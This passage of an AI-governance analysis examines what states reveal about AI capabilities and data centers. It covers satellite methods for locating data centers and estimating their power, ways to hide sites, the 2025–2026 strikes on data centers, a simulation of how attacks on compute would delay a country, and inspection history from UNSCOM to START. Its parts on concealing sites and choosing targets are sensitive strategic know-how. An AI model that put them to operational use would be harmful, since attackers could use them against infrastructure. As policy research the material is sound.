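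The value of revealing a capability can change with how easily a rival can counter it. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring in the US Navy told the Soviets, who developed longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay near home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of its ability to track them and spoke about it openly, because it thought the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast interview, Long recalls a former official explaining that the United States wanted to "show the Soviets the mountain" of American industrial strength and convince them that it was too high to climb.

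Long thinks revealing a secret weapon works better in peacetime than in a crisis. If a state reveals one to end a crisis but gets no lasting settlement, its rival can fix the weakness the weapon exploits and return to the dispute two years later.

### Applying the theory to an AI lead

A large fleet of data centers resembles the mountain. The leader can show it off because the laggard cannot match it quickly. A training method is closer to CANOPY WING, because the leader may have nothing else as good and the laggard could adopt it in its next training run. The theory therefore suggests that a leader will disclose its scale but not its methods.

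The leader could also publish what a model can do without explaining how it does it. According to Green and Long, the United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise argues that a state can reveal what a weapon does and keep the technical data secret.

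This separation may be harder to maintain in AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even showing that something is possible can intensify competition, because the laggard learns that the effort is worthwhile. A display may also make a rival spend more. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, sees this as a possible benefit of revealing weapons, since the rival may waste money on defenses against something it only partly understands. A leader in AI might regret prompting such spending if the laggard used the money for more chips or for sabotage.

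### Applying the theory to an AI lag

A laggard has a weakness to hide until it can repair it, as Britain did between the world wars. Because a frontier data center takes years to build, a laggard short of compute could be open to pressure for a long time. It may therefore prefer to let others overestimate it, though this risks provoking a rival that fears being overtaken.

The theory also exposes a problem for MAIM, which depends on each side's ability to sabotage the other. A laggard's secret access to the leader's computers is the kind of capability that Green and Long expect states to hide. The leader may not believe the laggard's claim to have this access, but will close off the access if the laggard proves it.

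Some threats weaken once a rival knows about them, but knowing that missiles exist does not make a data center any harder to hit. The threats a laggard can display most safely are therefore near the top of MAIM's escalation ladder.

### What each side would accept first

A leader should find it easiest to disclose the size of its largest sites, which are hard to hide anyway, and test results that do not reveal its methods. It has the most reason to withhold its methods and schedules from the laggard. A laggard can more easily offer pledges about how it will use AI, but will resist disclosing test results that confirm it is behind or a full list of its sites.

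Leaders and laggards can both accept reports of accidents and general discussion of how to test models, the two subjects the United States and China have started with. But Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can support.

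A laggard might disclose more if it got something in return. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes sustain itself because each side gains by keeping it. It would be hard to arrange now because, according to VOA, Trump does not want to share the US technological lead with China.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that can each race or accept a moratorium. If both pause, the frontrunner is more likely to win when the technology is less uncertain, and with no uncertainty even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. A laggard that learned exactly how far behind it was might therefore reject a pause it would otherwise have accepted, unless it found losing acceptable.

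Both sides may be reluctant to propose anything first. Weisiger points out that if a government seems eager for arms control, its rival may expect concessions in other disputes. The more Washington stresses the value of a hotline, the more Beijing can show resolve by not answering it. The AI incident channel could have the same problem if one government appeared to need it more than the other.

### When both believe they are behind

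Two states can each wrongly believe that the other is ahead. In the row of the race table with enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the average capability is 1. Suppose both states have a capability of 1.5, but each mistakenly thinks its own is 0.5 and so expects to be behind. Under the formula for a state that knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.75, which raises the chance of a disaster from 25% to 75%.

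Correcting the mistake might not help, because the two states would discover that they are exactly level. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of zero means no precautions. But under Emery-Xu and colleagues' assumptions, two equal states at maximum enmity have a safety level of 2 ÷ m, up to a limit of 1. Both states take full precautions if m is 2. If m is 20, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of a disaster is 90%. Whether the two should compare capabilities therefore depends on how much a small lead in AI is worth, which nobody has measured.

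Two rival governments may never compare their progress if each thinks it is behind. Each expects disclosure to reveal its weakness, so both keep quiet and prepare for the worst. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side regards as reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. If one government builds a data center to catch up, its rival may conclude that it has fallen further behind.

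It can take years to discover such a mistake. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

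## How much a declared location adds to what is already visible

A leading state loses little by declaring the size of its largest data centers, because its rivals can see them anyway. The same may be true of their locations. If foreign satellites have photographed a site and a public database lists its owner and power capacity, a government tells rivals almost nothing new by confirming that the site exists. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish article about Epoch AI's map of data centers, concludes that the era of invisible AI factories is ending. On this view, locations are no longer secret, and a state can get the benefits of declaring its sites while giving up almost nothing.

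This is largely right for the biggest sites, especially in the United States, but less clearly right for smaller ones. It doesn't apply to what goes on inside the buildings.

### How outsiders find and measure a data center

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually get a rough location from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases, then narrow it down with satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in a Mississippi county, they looked for freshly cleared land there, found likely buildings, and compared them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's data centers in Ohio, they also happened to notice others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

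An AI data center resembles a warehouse or factory from above, but it can be recognized by its combination of rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, backup generators, and a large connection to the electrical grid. Public records provide much of the remaining information. Backup generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air quality permit, and the application may include the owner's name, blueprints, and the number of buildings planned. Local governments often put these files online. An American declaration would therefore repeat some facts that environmental rules have already made public.

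To estimate how much power the computing hardware can draw, Epoch AI counts the cooling units:

computing power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

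They can then estimate the number of chips by dividing the electrical power available for computing by the power needed per chip. Servers and networking raise the power needed per chip by a factor of about 1.74, so 100 megawatts would support about 57,000 chips that each draw a kilowatt themselves. Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from the owner's purchases and the date the building opened.

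Equipment makers' specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data. They have also made larger mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they misidentified the type of cooling and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

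Errors like these matter much more to a treaty inspector than to an attacker. If two states agreed to limit each site to 500 megawatts, an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 would not settle whether a site was over the limit. An attacker only needs to know where the site is and that it is large. Publishing an exact power figure for a known site may therefore reassure a rival while giving it little help in choosing targets.

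### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

When the map appeared in November 2025, press accounts disagreed about one of its main figures. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, wrote that hidden facilities accounted for roughly 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. PurePC reported that 15% was the share Epoch AI had located.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the 13 American sites on the hub's original map at the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, out of roughly 15 million delivered to customers. The map therefore left out about 85% of the world's AI compute.

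The map has since grown to 99 sites. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of global AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

Most of that remainder is not necessarily secret. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, prioritizes large sites, and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States. It also warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. A foreign intelligence service may know about many of the omitted sites, since it can use satellites and informants as well as public sources, but no public source shows how many it knows about.

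### What the images leave out

Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular data center is often secret. Satellite images may therefore reveal a data center's owner without revealing the AI company that a rival is worried about.

A facility's purpose is even harder to establish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to identify their customers.

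Satellite images show when workers clear the land, when a building gets its roof, and sometimes whether the building is in use. In an August 2026 image of Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI judged one building to be operational because the structure was complete and some of the cooling fans had left the colored traces that moving objects produce in satellite images. Another building was still under construction. A rival can therefore often follow the construction schedule without any declaration. But it can't infer the training schedule from running fans, because a data center also needs them when it is answering customers' questions.

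How much is already visible also varies by country. Many governments publish fewer permits than American ones do, which makes future expansion harder to see. Epoch AI notes that substations in China are often inside a building, while American ones are usually in the open. A rival would therefore learn more from a declaration by a country with few public records than from an identical declaration by the United States.

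### Whether a state could hide a large site

A state that wanted to hide a one-gigawatt data center would have to conceal the building work, the power supply and the heat. The sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were projected by their companies to take, between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Free satellite images of moderate quality are available often enough to show land clearing in that time. Building underground would hide the halls, but the heat would still have to be released outside.

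Smaller sites have a better chance of staying hidden. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat. A state could also spread a gigawatt of capacity over more than ten sites of less than 100 megawatts each. This would suit running finished models better than a large training run, which is simplest at one site.

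The sites on Epoch AI's map don't show how well a determined government could hide a data center. Private companies built most of them, announced many of them, and had little reason to disguise them from satellites. Researchers also can't count the sites they have missed. They did find China's missile silos on commercial satellite images, which is some evidence that a government can't hide a site for long. But a modest data center in an industrial park would probably be harder to spot than a silo field, which covers a large area of empty land.

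A government is therefore unlikely to keep a gigawatt site secret for long from a rival with good satellites, but it might be able to hide a site of a few dozen megawatts. It could also put a sensitive project inside a large, well-known commercial data center, so that the rival would know where the building is but not that the project is there.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

The 2026 attacks give some idea of what attackers wanted to know. On March 1, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and an explosion damaged a third site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes damaged the buildings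 and cut power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Banks and delivery services reported disruptions, and the Emirati stock market closed for two days, according to NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare*.

Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon's data centers in both countries were still offline. That month Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the facilities, although Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations notes that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions.

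Amazon's first statement did not say whose drones had hit the sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because Amazon ran computing work for the US military there, and Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, said that more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that some contractor data might have been affected. According to the Slovenian newspaper article *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, published by Delo, it is unclear whether Iran hit the Bahrain site on purpose, because Amazon attributed the damage to a nearby strike.

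TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard said in July it had struck Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. The claim comes from one side in the war and needs independent confirmation. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus that the Emirates is reportedly reconsidering. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

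Reports of the March strikes do not describe any disclosure that led Iran to the sites. Iran said it attacked the Bahrain data center because of what it was used for, and it was willing to act on a belief about that use that Amazon never confirmed. Keeping the customers' identities private did not protect the building. A truthful statement that it held no important military work might have helped, but only if Iran had believed it during a war.

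### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications for about a month before Ukraine's best-known strikes in October. On September 23, a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the web hosting company MiroHost. In a Scientific American article that Interfax-Ukraine published in Ukrainian, Chris Stokel-Walker reports that only about one customer in 20 was affected, because the company had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Another attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet access.

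On October 8, a drone started a fire at a data center run by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and operations there stopped. A second attack soon afterwards disabled several modules at the company's site in the Kaluga region, according to The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Drones also hit a third Yandex site, in Vladimir. The following week they struck a data center in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which said its services continued normally.

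President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first strikes, but said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centers and added, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion." According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, which summarizes a Politico report, the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. Yandex later acknowledged it could not recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

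Disclosure could have played a part here. Yandex develops its AI models on three supercomputers, two of them at Sasovo. It had described the machines publicly in 2021, and a post on its blog gave their locations. Anyone who wanted to set back Russian AI could have learned from Yandex which buildings mattered. Sanctions would make the American-designed chips inside hard for Russia to replace.

There is no public evidence that Ukraine used the post, though, and it had little need to. Sasovo was one of Yandex's five major data centers and held tens of thousands of servers, so it would have been an obvious target even without supercomputers. The October attacks also affected facilities linked to the social media company VK and the Russian tax service, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. The attacks look like a campaign against digital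 infrastructure in general.

Neither Iran nor Ukraine appears to have attacked because it feared what an AI project might become. Both were already at war, as in Mueller's Taiwan scenario, and a declaration that the sites were not building superintelligence would have been irrelevant.

A statement about a site's use would carry more weight because it could affect the legal case for an attack. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, says a data center is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military operations and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Running military AI could meet this test, but hosting propaganda accounts would not. An owner who declares that a site does military work therefore gives an attacker both a reason to strike and a legal argument for doing so. Declaring the site civilian makes a strike harder to justify but may not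 prevent one. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, thinks the strikes on Yandex probably broke international law.

### How long the loss of compute would delay a country

The value of a target list also depends on what an attacker could achieve with it. A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese AI compute suggests that even very large attacks would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. It makes the following assumptions:

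- Each country must reach a set amount of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.
- China has about 14% of the world's AI compute today and 9% by the time of the attack, because American controls on chip sales, smuggling and remote access have tightened.
- More compute also speeds up research on algorithms, so losing chips slows both.
- The country under attack keeps building data centers as planned, however much this costs.

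The attacks vary in how much compute they destroy, whether they also hit chip production, and whether they continue as new data centers open. Destroying 50% to 90% of existing compute has little effect on its own, because factories make more and better chips each year, so each year adds more compute than the last.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to triple this every year (an invented growth rate). An attack destroys 90 units, but construction continues on schedule. The country then has 210 units after one year instead of 300, and 810 after two years instead of 900. It reaches 300 units only about three months late.

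Damaging chip production causes a much longer delay, especially if it happens early. But by the time a government has seen models powerful enough to make it act, its rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. The longest delays come from destroying most new data centers as they open, which would amount to a continuing war. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

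The victim can also reallocate its surviving compute. In one scenario, the government gives nine-tenths of it to the country's leading developer, which stops serving customers and does only research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip production. A lighter attack can leave the leading developer with more compute than it had before.

These results rest on forecasts of algorithmic progress and chip supply that nobody can check yet. Assuming uninterrupted construction probably understates how effective attacks would be, since investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centers during a war. The simulation covers only the destruction of compute. Stealing a model, corrupting a training run or killing researchers would have different effects.

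If the results are roughly right, declaring sites that are already visible would not change much. An attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites to gain a year or more, and it can already see many of them by satellite. The sites the attacker has not found matter more than their size suggests. Suppose a country's leading developer normally uses 20 of the country's 100 units of compute. An attacker destroys every site it knows about, which removes 90 units, and the government gives the developer nine of the remaining ten. The developer still has almost half its former compute. If a declaration had also exposed half of those last ten units, the same share of what was left would give the developer less than a quarter. The danger is the same as in the case of Chinese nuclear secrecy, where an attacker could use an announced total to work out when to stop looking.

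### Hiding, hardening and restricting images

Governments and companies have responded to the attacks mainly by protecting or duplicating their data centers. Ukraine's digital minister said the country was moving digital infrastructure underground. TechRadar's Swedish-language article *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* reports that Russia's digital ministry has recommended camouflage, anti-drone nets, jamming equipment and underground construction. The recommendations divide data centers into strategic, economic and corporate sites, presumably so that the most important get the most protection. An investor quoted in the article estimated the added cost at 5–10% of a site's price and thought it well worth paying.

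If Russia published that classification, an attacker would have a ranked list. Heavier protection could also reveal which data centers matter most, because one with unusual defenses is probably important.

Backup capacity avoids this problem. MiroHost lost its building but kept most of its customers online. By November, Russian companies were looking for reserve capacity in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and President Putin had ordered private data centers to set aside 10% of their capacity for possible state use. Yandex once told the public where its supercomputers were, but it has now opened an ordinary cloud data center without disclosing even the region.

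Because this kind of secrecy depends on what satellites can see, a government may also try to restrict the images. This can backfire, as it did in Russia in 2025. Shortly after Ukrainian drones hit military airfields deep inside the country, Yandex blurred factories and research institutes on its online maps, reportedly on the defense ministry's orders. *Rusko nechtěně odhalilo své vojenské areály, přikázalo jejich rozmazání na mapách*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz, notes that the blurred places in Moscow remained visible on Google Maps. Anyone could compare the two services to get a partial list of the buildings the ministry considered sensitive.

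Restricting every source would avoid this, but it would require foreign cooperation. Epoch AI uses pictures from American and European companies and free images from a European public satellite program. Major powers also have their own satellites, which commercial restrictions would not affect. A ban would hinder an armed group or a state with few satellites more.

Independent researchers would lose the most if detailed satellite images became unavailable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes two efforts that rely on such images, one by Epoch AI, which publishes its data, and one by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its model to companies. Without the images, outsiders would have to rely more on permits and on what companies chose to announce. They would find it harder to tell whether a government had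 left a site off its declaration, and detecting such omissions is one of the main reasons to have a declaration checked.

A narrower restriction might be easier to justify. During a war, a supplier could delay images that show where a strike landed and what it missed, while continuing to sell older images of the same area. The delay would deprive an attacker of current information but would hardly affect researchers who follow construction over months.

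### What each disclosure adds for an attacker

Of the three kinds of disclosure, a site's workload usually adds the most to what an attacker can already see, followed by its training schedule and then its location.

A rival can't learn a data center's workload from a satellite image or a building permit. Someone who knows the workload can tell which of many similar buildings is worth the risk of an attack, or where to look for model weights to steal. Iran said it attacked Bahrain because of what it believed about the workload there. This information can go out of date, because a developer can move its next project to another data center, but few sites are large enough for a frontier training run.

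A training schedule is also invisible from outside, but it is less useful alone. A rival that knows a run will end in March cannot act on that date unless it also knows where the run is taking place. Once the run ends, the schedule is only a guide to how long the next one might take.

Declaring the location of a gigawatt site adds less than declaring its workload or schedule, because a capable rival almost certainly knows the location already. Confirming it barely raises s, the chance that an attack succeeds in the earlier formula. Weaker states and armed groups gain more from a published list, since it saves them the work of searching. For a small or disguised site that nobody has found, the address is the most dangerous thing to reveal, because a rival can't use the workload or schedule until it knows the site exists.

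A state could therefore publish a list of its well-known sites at little risk. But the list would do little to reassure a rival that already has photographs of the sites and wants to know what the chips are computing.

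## What happened when rivals opened military sites to each other

A public list of large data centers gives a capable rival little information that it doesn't already have from satellites. Inspectors who go inside learn much more, and the owner's security then depends on how their governments use that information. No country is publicly known to have let a rival's inspectors into a frontier data center. But governments have argued about opening their weapons sites for a century and have sometimes done it, and those cases give some evidence on whether monitors exploit what they learn.

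### Spying through the inspections in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), could inspect any site in the country without notice, question staff and install cameras. Iraq agreed to the detailed terms only under heavy pressure from the Council. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reports that more than 7,000 inspectors served over seven years.

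Iraq hid much of its weaponry, so UNSCOM asked the United States for surveillance technology. The soldiers and spies who concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who listened to them to find weapons would also learn how they protected him.

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the United States monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam's innermost security forces on and off for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. According to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work. The officials denied working with UNSCOM to eavesdrop as part of an effort to overthrow Saddam. Scott Ritter, a former US marine who resigned from UNSCOM in August 1998, said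 his team threw away anything it heard about Saddam's personal safety. But he also said, in a news report archived by Global Policy Forum, that the United States took over the eavesdropping in April 1998 and could soon listen remotely.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported another one, which the United States had concealed from them (Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM's camera system covered more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras began sending pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations that could pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Aircraft and satellites have difficulty intercepting such messages.

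Most of these messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops, but American military planners found the messages valuable. US officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control but went ahead because the stakes were high and discovery seemed unlikely.

The evidence for the first operation is strong, since US officials confirmed it. The account of the hidden antennas relies on documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, doubted it because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy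 On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find concealed weapons. In 2002 Ekéus said that Washington had sought information on Saddam's whereabouts and on how his security services were organized, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002).

### Whether inspection data guided the 1998 strikes

In December 1998 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew his inspectors. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. President Clinton said the strikes targeted Iraq's weapons programs and its ability to threaten its neighbors.

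William Arkin, an independent defense analyst, studied the list of 100 targets and contacted almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, published in the Washington Post in January 1999, he reported that 49 of the targets belonged to the regime itself, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of guard units. Another 35 were part of the air defense system, and only 13 were linked to chemical or biological weapons or ballistic missiles. In 1991 American aircraft had hit just two installations linked to Saddam's protection, but in 1998 such installations made up a fifth of the list.

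Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM compiled for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders pilots and missile crews used to attack those buildings. UNSCOM had also cataloged equipment at missile plants that Iraq would struggle to replace, which showed planners what would be most damaging to destroy.

*Operation DESERT FOX* (Conversino 2005), a study for the US Air Force's Air University, also found that planners benefited from UNSCOM's information, but it relies partly on Arkin and so is not independent confirmation. The planners had other sources too. They had learned about Iraq's air defenses from years of patrols in its airspace, and American aircraft had already bombed some of the palaces in 1991. The inspections probably helped planners choose and locate targets, especially among the security services, but Arkin's account does not show how many of the 100 sites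 they would have found without the inspections.

The inspections were less useful for attacking the weapons they were meant to find. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, allowed strikes only on sites his planners had identified with great certainty, and they could not identify chemical or biological weapons plants that well.

Desert Fox also ended the inspections. Iraq kept UN inspectors out for the next four years and sped up its missile programs. Former senior Iraqi officials later told American investigators that if they had to live under sanctions, they preferred to have no inspectors. In 1999 a UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reported.

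### How Iraq's fear looked like guilt

After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even after suspending the programs. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for Saddam's life, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological and chemical weapons.

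Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them. But he also lived in them, and a search would reveal his security arrangements. The Special Security Organization was responsible both for hiding weapons programs and for keeping him alive. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed involved one of these places. In captured recordings of private meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. They had cause to worry because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

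Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance as proof that it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting Saddam. A rival in the earlier ten-site example would make the same mistake if it treated silence as evidence of danger.

Coe and Vaynman believe that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. That may be too optimistic. Clinton had said in 1998 that the best way to end the threat was a new Iraqi government, and although Iraq let inspectors back in in late 2002, the United States invaded a few months later. If the United States wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found, openness could not have prevented the war.

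### Iran's charge against the International Atomic Energy Agency

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers gave the International Atomic Energy Agency wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that this gap made sense, because access to the bases could have given the United States targets for a later attack. They cite a 2015 article by Austin Long titled "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal."

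President Trump later withdrew from the agreement, although Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Iran was complying with it. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel. The agency rejected the accusation, which remains unproven.

The attackers could find the largest sites without a leak, because Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had appeared in the agency's reports and in the press for years, and Israel had its own spies in Iran. Inside information would have been more useful for learning, for example, where Iran stored its enriched uranium or which scientists did what. The evidence for exploitation is therefore much weaker than in Iraq, where US officials admitted some of it.

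Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025. The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections might resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the agency's governing board passed a resolution demanding more information. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in early 2026. Iran had allowed inspections before the first attack and restricted them before the second, so neither policy prevented an attack.

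### Britain and the bare cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships by treaty without inspections, because each could count on spies and newspapers to discover a battleship that took years to build. They also discussed limits on armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors because a factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak.

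Britain refused to admit inspectors. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the problem the "bareness of the cupboard." The government was particularly worried about France, which Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend against a German attack. Inspectors would have shown that Britain could hardly keep that promise. The United States similarly worried that Japan might learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

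Nobody inspected Britain, so the case shows only that its government feared exposure. The evidence for that fear is good because it comes from papers that ministers did not write for the public. The British were afraid that an ally would stop relying on them, a harm that disclosure can cause even if no enemy uses it to plan an attack.

### Why the Soviet Union rejected Open Skies

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the idea as a cover for spying. Coe and Vaynman found American documents suggesting that the Soviets had reason for concern. In 1951 the CIA had studied what each side would learn from inspections under a broad disarmament agreement. It expected both sides to pick up incidental information on subjects such as the economy, training and weapons quality,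 and thought the United States would gain relatively more because Soviet society was so closed.

A top secret American paper of 1963 took a similar view of Soviet motives. According to the paper, Moscow mainly worried that access to Soviet territory would reveal more targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet weapons before they could be used. It also said Soviet leaders objected on principle to a foreign authority on their soil that they did not control.

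Soviet behavior elsewhere suggests that this was more than a dislike of inspectors. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Antarctic Treaty, where they posed no threat to its forces elsewhere. The same year it proposed to the UN that inspections expand as disarmament progressed, so that foreigners would gain access only as the forces they could help target were reduced.

The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted the moral advantage. Since the Soviets rejected the 1955 plan, nobody can know how the United States would have used the photographs. But it began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union in 1956, so it wanted such photographs for more than reassurance.

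### How the INF Treaty was made safer to inspect

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites alone could not verify this, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not accept their own proposal either. Soviet inspectors in American factories might have learned about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods, and the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

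When talks resumed in 1985, the negotiators looked for a form of inspection that would reveal less. The United States proposed access to only one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could detect banned missiles leaving without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. The Americans knew this would let the Soviet Union hide some violations, but considered it good enough to deter serious cheating.

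Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. According to memoirs and accounts of Politburo meetings, they concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly affect the balance of power. When an AI company or a defense ministry objects to inspections for security reasons, a government might likewise ask which secrets a rival could actually use.

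Both countries had agreed to destroy the missiles concerned, so their locations would soon be worthless to an attacker. There is no sign that either side used the inspections to prepare an attack, though such plans would be secret. The treaty collapsed many years later for other reasons. Russia deployed a banned missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Missile bases under START and New START

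The START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010 went further, because they covered weapons that both countries would keep. Each side reported the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The other side checked these reports with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements. Baker found no known major failure in the INF, START and New START monitoring systems. The monitoring detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as developing a banned type of missile.

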